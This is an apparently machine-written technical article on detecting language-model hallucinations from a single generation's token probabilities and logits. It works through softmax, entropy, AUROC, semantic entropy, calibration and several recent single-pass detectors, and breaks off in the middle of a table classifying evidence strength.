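# Detecting Hallucinations from Output Logits in a Single Pass: Token Uncertainty and Lost Evidence Strength

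## Logits, token probabilities and what a hallucination signal must do

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule uses those scores to pick one. The resulting text is usually fluent, but sometimes it is false or conflicts with a document the user supplied. Researchers call such output hallucination. The network already computes the scores, so using them as a warning would not require computing anything new to obtain them. If a name, date or dosage scored only slightly higher than the alternatives, it may need checking. Whether this works depends on what the scores measure and how one defines hallucination.

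### From hidden state to chosen token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the prompt "So long and thanks for" to explain how a language model predicts the next token. The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update based on the current and earlier tokens. The last layer's vector at the final position is the hidden state used to predict the next token. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The network rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers per vocabulary token. The product of a token's row and the rescaled hidden state is that token's logit, which can be any real number.

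The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, Z:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Z, where Z = exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … over the whole vocabulary

Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more. Jurafsky and Martin reduce the vocabulary to four words, and their logits give the following values.

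| Next word | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.320 | 0.44 | −0.81 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.460 | 0.33 | −1.11 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.15 | −1.91 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.08 | −2.51 |

Here Z is about 7.49 and its natural logarithm, log Z, is 2.01. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, since adding the same constant to all four logits doesn't change the probabilities.

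The system then uses these probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, "all". Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "that" about one time in twelve. Many systems also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, and a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. Because the same logits can give different probabilities for the same token, any score based on probabilities should be reported with its temperature. After choosing a token, the system appends it to the prompt and repeats the process.

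### Log-probability, entropy and perplexity

A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability, which equals its logit minus log Z. For "all" that is 1.2 − 2.01 = −0.81. The closer the value is to zero, the more probable the token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. This sum falls as the answer grows, so many scores use the mean over tokens instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this length normalisation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, though they concede that it has little theoretical justification.

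Entropy describes the entire distribution and takes no account of which token the system chose. One multiplies each probability by its log-probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

For the four words the terms are 0.36, 0.37, 0.28 and 0.20, which add up to an entropy of 1.21. Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability. Its maximum for four words is log 4, or 1.39, when all are equally likely, so this distribution is rather flat. If sampling produced "that", the log-probability of the chosen token would drop to −2.51, but the entropy would still be 1.21.

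Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise, where surprise is negative log-probability. For a single distribution, that average is the entropy. The perplexity here is 3.36, so the choice among the four words is about as uncertain as an even choice among slightly more than three. For a generated text, the average is over the tokens that appear, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.44 and 0.80 has a perplexity of about 1.7. Perplexity and mean log-probability always rank answers in the same order of reliability, so choosing between them is a matter of convenience.

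None of these quantities is the probability that a statement is true. The 0.44 for "all" estimates how likely that token is to come next in the text. Training adjusts the network to raise the log-probability of each next token in the training text, and as Jurafsky and Martin point out, nothing in that procedure enforces truth. Any link between low token probability and error has to be established empirically for particular models and tasks.

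### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed more than once. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to summarisation, where it came to mean anything the source document does not support, even if true. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, it came to mean fluent content that is factually wrong. In their example, a model reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher could call this a hallucination, while someone who works on open questions could call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone judging whether an output is a hallucination needs to state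 what they are treating as true and which source prevails when two conflict.

We can define a hallucination as generated content that is factually incorrect or that the supplied context does not support, which is close to the definition Liang and colleagues use. This covers two kinds of failure that need separate treatment. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature has made a factual error, because the winner was Jon Fosse. If an article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast and a model's summary says the company beat it, the model has made an ungrounded claim. Either failure can occur alone. A summary may add a true fact that the article never mentions, or it may faithfully repeat a false claim from the article.

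The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" do not help much here because they are used in two ways. In an older usage that Liu and colleagues describe, intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source and extrinsic ones cannot be verified from it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) follows a newer usage, in which intrinsic hallucinations lack support in the information supplied with the prompt and extrinsic ones lack support in the knowledge the model should have picked up in training. "Lack of grounding" and "factual error" are plainer names for these newer categories.

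Farquhar and colleagues use the term "confabulations" for a narrower class of claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the correct variant of a protein on one run and a neighbouring variant on the next. By contrast, a model that has absorbed a common misconception repeats it every time. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, observe that entropy stays low in such cases because the distribution has a sharp peak on the wrong answer. These confident errors are therefore hard to detect with any score that measures how spread out the candidates are.

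### Two kinds of uncertainty

Two kinds of uncertainty can flatten a language model's next-token probabilities. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when several outcomes are acceptable or chance decides between them, so more knowledge would not remove it. A model asked to name a fruit faces this kind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be resolved with more information. A model asked for the founding year of an obscure village probably faces this second kind, which is the kind a hallucination detector should mainly catch.

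The boundary between the two shifts with the inputs, the outputs and the range of models one assumes, as Liang and colleagues stress, drawing on earlier work by Hüllermeier and Waegeman. If the colleague says "good morning" only before nine, some of what looked like chance came from not knowing the time. The choice of output space matters just as much, because "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different token sequences but the same answer. A model split evenly between them is uncertain about the tokens but not about the meaning.

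There is a formal way to divide the total, the Bayesian decomposition:

H[y | x] = E[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x]

Here x is the input, y the output and θ the model's parameters. Many versions of the model, each with different parameters, could be compatible with the training data. The aleatoric part is the average entropy within each version, and the epistemic part is how much the versions' predictions differ (the mutual information, I). This decomposition requires a probability distribution over parameters, which researchers can only approximate for a large language model. A single generation comes from one setting of θ, so it contains no differences between versions. Any score from one generation that is supposed to isolate epistemic uncertainty must therefore rest on a further assumption about what the logits mean.

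### One generation or ten more

A single-pass signal is a score computed from one generation, without sampling further answers. It may use the log-probability of each chosen token, the entropy at each position or the raw logits. Judging a whole answer also requires a rule for combining positions. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", most tokens are routine and the main risk of a factual error is at "Canberra". Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from that word, while taking the minimum probability may pick out a harmless choice of wording. Some methods therefore weight tokens by their importance to the meaning.

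Repeated sampling instead assumes that a model's answers to the same question should agree if it has the relevant knowledge. The best-known example is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues compute in three steps.

1. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, ten in their main experiments, at temperature 1 so that the answers can vary. A separate answer at low temperature serves as the one to be judged.
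2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test as replies to a question about the French capital.
3. The probabilities of the answers in each group add up to a probability for that meaning, and the entropy formula is then applied to the meanings.

A simpler variant of semantic entropy counts the answers in each group instead of using their probabilities. If eight of ten answers share one meaning and two share another, the entropy is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.50. It is zero if all ten have the same meaning, even if their wording differs, and log 10, or 2.30, if all ten have different meanings.

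*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates that methods that sample several answers, such as semantic entropy, take five to ten times as much computation as ordinary generation. Grouping the answers adds more, because the procedure compares each new answer with one member of every existing group. Ten answers therefore need between 9 and 45 pairwise comparisons, each in two directions. Semantic entropy is also a property of the question, so every answer to that question receives the same value, whereas a log-probability is specific to one answer. Ten samples can all repeat the same misconception, so Farquhar and colleagues do not present the method as a guarantee of factuality.

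### Ranking answers and detecting hallucinations

Most comparisons between such scores report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a model answers five questions, each with a supplied passage.

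| Answer | Confidence score | Factually correct | Supported by the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | no |
| B | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.6 | no | yes |
| D | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| E | 0.2 | no | no |

Three correct answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except D against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The same scores can also be tested on grounding, where B, C and D have support and A and E do not. All three supported answers outscore E and none outscores A, so the AUROC is 3/6, or 0.50, which means that scores that rank correctness fairly well are no better than chance at finding unsupported claims.

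The 0.83 is weaker than it looks, even as evidence about factual error. Most tests count an answer as correct if it matches a reference under some rule, such as shared words or another model's judgement, and they may count a refusal as wrong although it asserts nothing false. Wrong answers include learned misconceptions and reasoning mistakes as well as confabulations. Agnimo and colleagues add that response length can distort comparisons. If long answers are more often wrong, a score that only tracks length will appear to detect errors, so they include a token count as a baseline. A good ranking of whole answers also does not establish that the token with the lowest score is the false one.

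AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the table would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.9 is a 90 per cent chance of being right. That depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and observed frequency. Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking either. Liang and colleagues give the example of a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy, which has zero calibration error but cannot rank anything.

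### Three views of the output scores

Researchers disagree about how much a single generation can contribute to hallucination detection, and about where in the computation to look for a signal. The most conservative view is that log-probability and entropy, sensibly combined over an answer, already capture the useful information in the output scores. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that softmax discards the total strength of support for the candidate tokens and keeps only its division among them. Their LogTokU method treats the largest logits as evidence. The work of Liang and colleagues supports a third view, that one must look beyond the output layer to the hidden states and the updates that form them, because information can be lost at each step before the model produces a token.

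## The case for token probabilities

On the conservative view, a doubtful fact should show up as a low probability, because training penalises a language model whenever its probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. A detector has to read that probability at the token that carries the fact, since combining it with the probabilities of other tokens can hide it. There is also a practical argument for token probabilities. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lowest Span Confidence* that most commercial services return the generated tokens with at most their log-probabilities, so methods that need hidden states cannot run on them.

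### Why training rewards calibrated probabilities

The pre-training loss is the negative log-probability of each next token. Suppose a model assigns 70 per cent probability to its preferred answer on a group of questions, and that answer is right 60 per cent of the time. If we treat all other answers as a single alternative, the average loss is −(0.6 log 0.7 + 0.4 log 0.3) = 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60 per cent reduces the loss to its minimum, 0.673. Overconfidence and underconfidence therefore both raise the average loss.

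Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, turn this reasoning into a theorem about whole answers grouped by meaning. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment that raises or lowers the leading answer's probability according to its current value would reduce the loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pre-training makes every improvement that is easy to learn. An adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long calculation, where the final answer depends on steps the model has not yet written.

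Their experiments largely support this. In more than 650 tests, on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they drew 50 responses to each mathematical or factual question and grouped them by meaning. They then compared the largest group's share of the responses with how often that group was right. Base models, which have only been pre-trained, were well calibrated in nearly every test when they answered in a word or a sentence, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. Since each confidence value here comes from 50 samples, the result is evidence about the model's distribution over answers, and only indirect evidence for scores from one generation.

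A calibrated model can still often be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on a base model's errors, which implies that a base model that never erred could not be calibrated. But a detector only needs the errors to have lower probabilities than the correct answers.

### What post-training changes

Most people use models that have been through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures the effect of post-training on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It uses multiple-choice questions, where a single token (A, B, C or D) contains the whole answer, and takes that token's probability as the model's confidence. Its measure, expected calibration error,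 sorts the probabilities into ten bands and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across them.

The average error was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the instruction-tuned versions. It rose to 0.220 when the prompt also used the chat format people normally use with these models. Accuracy, meanwhile, rose from 68 to 73 per cent. The increase in error varied a lot between models. It went from 0.057 to 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma.

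It is less clear which part of post-training is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. Fine-tuning on example responses, which keeps the log-probability loss, left calibration fairly good, but tuning on preferences between responses, which replaces that loss, damaged it. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), which estimated confidence from ten samples per question, found a different pattern. A model trained with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning was slightly better calibrated than its base version (0.120 against 0.146, where lower is better), while two models with fine-tuning alone were worse than their base versions. Evaluation probably adds to the problem. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, so they reward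 confident guessing.

A detector can still rank answers well when the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. The training seems to have made the probabilities more extreme without disrupting their order. With only two candidates, changing the temperature changes the probabilities but not their order across questions, so the AUROC stays the same. With more candidates, the order can shift somewhat. The experiment is old, and the researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature can undo. Developers have since made such training a much larger part of model development.

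### From token scores to an answer score

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, give a theoretical argument for simply adding up the log-probabilities of one greedy answer. They start from scoring rules, which are functions that grade a predicted distribution against an outcome. The usual logarithmic rule leads to the entropy over all possible answers, which one can estimate only by sampling. A zero-one rule asks just whether the outcome is the most probable answer, and under that rule the aleatoric uncertainty is

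1 − p(y\*)

where y\* is the single most probable answer. Greedy decoding finds an approximation to y\* in one pass. Aichberger and colleagues oppose dividing the sum by the answer's length, since the result no longer approximates p(y\*). Their measure leaves out the epistemic part, and it concerns one exact string, so several correct wordings lower each other's probability.

Free choice of wording also causes problems for most other rules. Two answers to questions about when a village was founded illustrate this. The probabilities are invented, and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token.

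- Answer A gives the wrong year: The (0.95) village (0.97) was (0.98) founded (0.98) in (0.99) 1743 (0.25) full stop (0.97).
- Answer B gives the right year: In (0.30) 1820 (0.95) comma (0.50) people (0.20) settled (0.60) there (0.70) full stop (0.95).

The model could have opened answer B in several ways, and the comma is optional. Neither choice affects whether the answer is true, yet the comma adds over thirteen times as much to the average surprise as the year does (0.69 against 0.05). Predictable tokens distort the mean in the opposite direction. If answer A had seven more tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, its mean log-probability would rise from −0.22 to −0.12, although the year would be just as doubtful.

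| Rule | A (wrong year) | B (right year) | Ranked as more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | −0.22 | −0.64 | A |
| Lowest token probability | 0.25 | 0.20 | A |
| Mean log-probability of the two least likely tokens | −0.72 | −1.41 | A |
| Lowest average over two neighbouring words | 0.80 | 0.40 | A |
| Weighted mean log-probability, 70% of the weight on the year | −0.98 | −0.26 | B |
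| Probability of the year alone | 0.25 | 0.95 | B |

Qiao and colleagues propose the fourth rule. It averages the token probabilities within each word, including any attached punctuation, then averages each pair of neighbouring words and keeps the lowest result. It is meant to catch short errors while being less sensitive than the minimum to a single rare name or odd token split. Like the first three rules, it doesn't take meaning into account, so it can't distinguish uncertainty about a year from uncertainty about which of several suitable verbs to use.

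This pair of answers is a deliberately hard case. In most tests the answers are short and leave less room for rewording, and rules that score an answer by its least certain tokens do well. Qiao and colleagues report the following AUROCs for Llama-2-7B, using one of their two ways of judging correctness.

| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (perplexity) | 0.736 | 0.825 | 0.388 | 0.323 |
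| Lowest token | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.752 | 0.731 |
| Lowest neighbouring pair | 0.746 | 0.826 | 0.840 | 0.835 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.753 | 0.797 | 0.755 | 0.801 |

The first three rows combine the same token probabilities from a single response in different ways. On SQuAD, one rule scores much worse than guessing, while another beats semantic entropy. Outperforming perplexity on such a dataset therefore doesn't show that token probabilities lack the information needed to detect hallucinations. However, no rule is best in every case. With Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest token did better than the lowest pair on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

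Averaging over the worst few tokens is a compromise between the mean and the minimum. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests it on error scores from a trained detector, not on raw probabilities. Choosing among ten candidate solutions by their mean score over all tokens gave 31.8 per cent accuracy. Using only the worst tenth of tokens raised this to 34.3 per cent, while a majority vote gave 25.8 per cent.

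Weighting tokens by relevance addresses the wording problem. A second model estimates how much each token contributes to the meaning, so function words such as "the" and "of" count for little. How well this works depends on how well the second model understands the subject. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) warn in *ChemAU* that in chemistry a general model may treat two statements as equivalent when their key terms differ. In their example, a language model identifies yellow prussiate of potash as potassium ferricyanide, but the compound is potassium ferrocyanide.

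The same example shows why a token's position matters. The model repeats the wrong name in three successive reasoning steps, and its token score climbs from 0.72 to 0.81 to 1.0. The name becomes more likely because it already appears in the text, though nothing has confirmed it. ChemAU therefore takes the least likely token in each step and adds a penalty that is larger for earlier steps, so that a fixed threshold is more likely to catch the error in the step where it first appears.

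*LoRU* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence on context more systematically. It scored the same answer twice, once after a reasoning step and once as the reply to a direct question. The answer's mean log-probability was higher after the reasoning step in 63.7 per cent of 1,042 cases. The average increase over all cases was 0.30, and it was about as large when the reasoning step was wrong. A probability of 0.6 therefore means different things at different points in a long answer. To correct for this, LoRU ranks each token's uncertainty against a window of recent tokens and uses the ranks to select or weight the original scores. This improved the AUROC in 76.9 per cent of 65 settings, with an average relative gain of 5.5 per cent, and needed no training or extra passes through the model.

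Even so, *IUQ* (2026) reports that token-probability scores become less effective as answers get longer. It instead scores short answers to questions about individual claims. Probabilities work well on these short answers, but the method requires generating more text.

### Reading the first token of the answer

The best place to detect uncertainty in a short factual answer may be its beginning. If a model asked for the author of a book splits its probability among three names, the split should already be visible in the probabilities for the first token of the name. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) tested whether measuring uncertainty at this one position can replace repeated sampling.

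They let the model produce one greedy answer and find its first content-bearing token, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable candidates at that position, rescale their probabilities to add to one and compute the entropy H. First-token confidence is then

φ = 1 − H / log 100

The score is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. Values in between are harder to interpret. An even split between two names gives H = 0.69 and a confidence of 0.85, but if one candidate has a probability of 0.9 and the other 99 share the rest evenly, the confidence is only 0.83. The score is therefore useful only for ranking answers.

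Gabriel and Wang tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral v0.3 and Qwen2.5 (7 billion each) on 2,000 questions, 1,000 from each of PopQA and TriviaQA. The models answered without documents, and a larger Qwen model judged whether the answers were correct. The main comparison was between first-token confidence and semantic agreement. To measure semantic agreement, Gabriel and Wang sampled ten further answers at temperature 0.7, grouped them by meaning and took the share that fell in the same group as the greedy answer. They resampled the questions 1,000 times to calculate the p-values in the table, which test whether first-token confidence's lead could be due to chance.

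| Dataset and model | Accuracy | First-token AUROC | Semantic agreement AUROC | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama | 0.27 | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.082 |
| PopQA, Mistral | 0.25 | 0.842 | 0.775 | <0.001 |
| PopQA, Qwen | 0.19 | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.008 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.64 | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.105 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 0.62 | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.416 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.52 | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.014 |
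| Mean | 0.42 | 0.820 | 0.793 | |

First-token confidence scores higher than semantic agreement in all six rows, but the difference is significant in three, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that it matches semantic agreement. It needs about an eleventh as much generation, not counting the work of grouping answers for semantic agreement. Cruder forms of agreement did slightly worse, averaging 0.791 for matching the whole answer and 0.752 for matching just its first word. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave 0.700, although this was narrowly the best method for Qwen on TriviaQA.

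Gabriel and Wang also tested whether the ten samples add information beyond the first token. Correlations between first-token confidence and agreement among the samples ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, with a mean of 0.67. A logistic regression on both scores raised the AUROC over first-token confidence alone by 0.021 on average, and by 0.045 for Mistral on TriviaQA. They conclude that the first token already captures most of the information in sample agreement. That seems fair, but the average gain from adding the samples is nearly as large as first-token confidence's average lead of 0.027, so someone who considers the lead meaningful should not dismiss the gain.

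Answer length does not explain the result. Longer answers had slightly lower confidence, but on PopQA the correlation almost vanished after controlling for correctness. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral.

The study tested short English answers from three fairly small models, with only one value for the number of candidates and a judge from the same family as one of the models it graded. According to the paper, the score is not expected to catch confident errors. The study also left out the log-probability of the whole answer, the obvious single-pass competitor. The experiment therefore shows that one generation can rival eleven on such questions, but not that the first token is a better signal than a sum over all the answer's tokens. The method also depends on the answer's form. If an answer begins with "The village was founded in", the method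 measures entropy at "The", which is not on its list of tokens to skip, and the entropy there reveals little about the year.

### Reading log-probabilities as a time series

A detector could instead learn from examples which patterns of probability accompany errors. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) presents one that treats an answer as a time series. Its input at each position is 20 log-probabilities, one for the chosen token and 19 for the leading alternatives, plus five derived features, including the chosen token's rank and the entropy among the alternatives. It does not receive the text itself. A small bidirectional recurrent network with about 5 million parameters processes this series, averages its internal state over the 15 per cent of positions where that state is largest, and outputs a probability of hallucination.

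HALT needs training, for which Shapiro and colleagues used about 60,000 labelled responses from chat, summarisation, question answering and data description. They tested it on these four areas and six others, five of which are kinds of reasoning. They measured performance with macro-F1. An F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms, and macro-F1 averages the scores for hallucinated and faithful responses, so a detector that flags everything does badly.

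| Detector | Input | Overall macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with a threshold | one average per response | 0.340 |
| Logistic regression | summary statistics of the log-probabilities | 0.430 |
| Text classifier trained on the same data | text | 0.619 |
| Lettuce, an existing detector about 30 times larger | text | 0.640 |
| HALT, chosen token only | series of single log-probabilities | 0.593 |
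| HALT, top 20 | series of 20 log-probabilities | 0.670 |

Most of the improvement over summary statistics comes from keeping the log-probabilities in sequence. Doing this with the chosen token alone raises the score from 0.430 to 0.593, and including the alternative tokens adds another 0.077. This supports the view that token probabilities contain information that is lost in the usual averages. Length alone does not explain the result, since length predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT.

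However, the main benchmark does not quite test single-pass detection, because its responses came from various sources and Shapiro and colleagues fed them through Llama 3.1 8B to record the probability that this model would have given each token. Results were mixed on answers that Llama generated itself, where HALT reached an AUROC of 0.90 on SQuAD, 0.65 on CoQA and 0.59 on XSum, a summarisation dataset. The published figures for SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with 20 further samples, are 0.65, 0.91 and 0.68.

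A trained detector is also specific to one model. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama version to log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5, its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540, not far above the 0.507 for weighted random guessing. Once the labelled responses exist, training a new version takes only minutes on one graphics processor. The same training method gave macro-F1 scores between 0.593 and 0.670 on eight models with 360 million to 70 billion parameters.

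### Keeping the distribution of entropies

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, also look beyond the average, but without training a network. They collect the entropy at every token position in a set of earlier answers and build a reference curve F, where F(x) is the share of those tokens with an entropy of x or less. A new answer's Calibrated Entropy Score combines its mean and its maximum entropy:

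CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

If the mean is higher than 60 per cent of the reference entropies and the maximum is higher than 98 per cent, the score is √(0.60 × 0.98) = 0.77. A high score signals a likely hallucination. The supervised version builds the curve only from answers that a judge has labelled faithful. The unsupervised version uses all answers, so it needs no labels, and performed about as well.

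The experiments covered ten models, including four from OpenAI that are available only as a service, and eight question-answering datasets, with 500 responses for each of the 80 combinations. Token entropies in hallucinated and faithful answers had significantly different distributions, in the statistical sense, in 72 of the 80. After Villani and colleagues removed the difference in means, the shapes differed significantly in all 80. The differences were small. The widest gap between the two cumulative curves had a median of 0.10, and pooling thousands of tokens makes even slight differences significant.

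The gain in detection is small too. The unsupervised score beat perplexity on five of the eight datasets for both Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, with average AUROC differences of about 0.005 and 0.004 respectively. It won 66.8 per cent of pairwise comparisons with the 16 rival methods, but its average rank was statistically indistinguishable from that of semantic entropy and several other sampling methods. The score keeps only two numbers from each answer's distribution, so it may not use all of the difference in shape that the tests found.

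Villani and colleagues used the same 500 responses to build each reference curve and to evaluate the score, which could make the results look slightly better than they are. Their theoretical guarantees also assume that token entropies within an answer are independent, which is only roughly true. Because the method compares distributions, it loses power on answers of fewer than ten tokens. Gabriel and Wang designed first-token confidence for such short answers.

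## The case that normalisation discards evidence strength

First-token confidence, trained detectors such as HALT and averaging methods all start from probabilities. Ma and colleagues argue that this starting point is a problem because reliability depends on the total support that softmax discards, which they call evidence strength.

### A president and the future of the universe

Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem mainly with two prompts to LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. Asked to name a president, the model gave its top candidate, "Barack", a probability of only 0.377, because it had learned the names of many presidents and the probability was split among them. Asked about the future of the universe, it gave its answer a very high probability, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the model having learned only one hypothesis. A detector that flags low probabilities would therefore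 flag a correct answer to an easy question and accept an answer to an unsolved problem in physics.

The president half of the example is easy to accept because anyone can check that Barack Obama and Abraham Lincoln are both correct. The universe half is weaker because Ma and colleagues infer from the high probability that the model has learned only one hypothesis, without reporting how often its training text discusses the question. If thousands of documents give the same account, the high probability is well supported, even though physicists have not settled the matter.

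### Three examples or three thousand

A thought experiment avoids this difficulty. Suppose a model's training data contains one question 3 times, with the answers a, b and c once each, and another question 3,000 times, with each answer 1,000 times. If the model reproduces these frequencies, it gives each answer a probability of one third in both cases. One more example of a would raise its share to one half in the first case but only to 0.3336 in the second. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two cases differ greatly in reliability and that no score computed from probabilities can distinguish them.

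Logits could in principle preserve evidence strength. Three logits of 2 and three logits of 12 both give probabilities of one third, because softmax cancels the common level, the part that all the logits share. If more training examples raised the common level, the logits would preserve a difference that the probabilities lose. The thought experiment does not establish that more examples have this effect. It also assumes equal probabilities. A network trained on only three examples of a question will probably give much of the probability to tokens it learned from similar questions, so the probabilities may reflect some of the difference in training.

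Ma and colleagues think the loss matters more for language models than for ordinary classifiers. When a classifier labels a photograph as a cat or a dog, the labels exclude each other, so an even split in probability indicates doubt. Next tokens often do not exclude each other, and whether they do depends on the context. "Barack" and "George" exclude each other if the question is who was president in 2010, but both are acceptable if the question asks for any president.

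### Why correct answers compete in training

The training loss forces correct answers to compete even when they are compatible. Suppose the training data contain the president question twice, once with the answer "Barack" and once with "George". If p is the probability of "Barack" and q that of "George", the average loss is

L = −½ (log p + log q), where p + q ≤ 1

Putting probability on any third token raises the loss, so q = 1 − p at the optimum. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/p = 1/(1 − p), so p = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a loss of 1.20. The ideal model therefore gives each correct answer a probability of one half, even though neither answer is doubtful.

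Tokens compete in each training step, because a step on one example raises the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose "Barack" has probability 0.7 and "George" has 0.3. A step on the "Barack" example raises the "Barack" logit by 0.3 units and lowers the "George" logit by 0.3. A step on the "George" example raises the "George" logit by 0.7 and lowers the "Barack" logit by 0.7. Together, they lower the "Barack" logit by 0.4 and raise the "George" logit by 0.4. If both probabilities were 0.5, the changes would cancel.

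When N answers are equally common, the optimal probability for each is 1/N. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) notes that a score based on log-probability then gives every correct answer an uncertainty of log N (2.30 for ten answers), so this dilution counts as a gap in knowledge. Ma and colleagues would prefer an indicator that could give full confidence to both "Barack" and "George". Probabilities cannot do this because they must add up to 1.

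The dilution occurs in real models. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) presents 2,042 questions that each have several correct answers, such as the judges in the first season of a television show. On the world-knowledge questions, the probability of the top correct answer fell as the number of correct answers grew, while the sum of the top five probabilities stayed about the same. The models seem to have divided a fairly constant total probability among more candidates, as the training argument predicts.

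The match with 1/N is much looser. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts with known odds, such as rolling a six-sided die. Every response was a possible outcome, but the token probabilities consistently differed from the theoretical ones. This does not contradict the derivation, which concerns frequencies in the training text, where the six numbers on a die need not appear equally often. But it means that one cannot infer from a token's probability how many valid alternatives a model has learned.

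### Four cases

Ma and colleagues sort next-token predictions into four cases to separate the total amount of support from how evenly it is divided. They describe low total support as high epistemic uncertainty and an even division as high aleatoric uncertainty, and compute both from the largest logits. Their examples come from a LLaMA-2 answer to a medical question.

| Case | Total support | Division | Example | Reading from probability alone |
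|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant knowledge | low | even | recommending the metal chromium to diabetes patients | unreliable |
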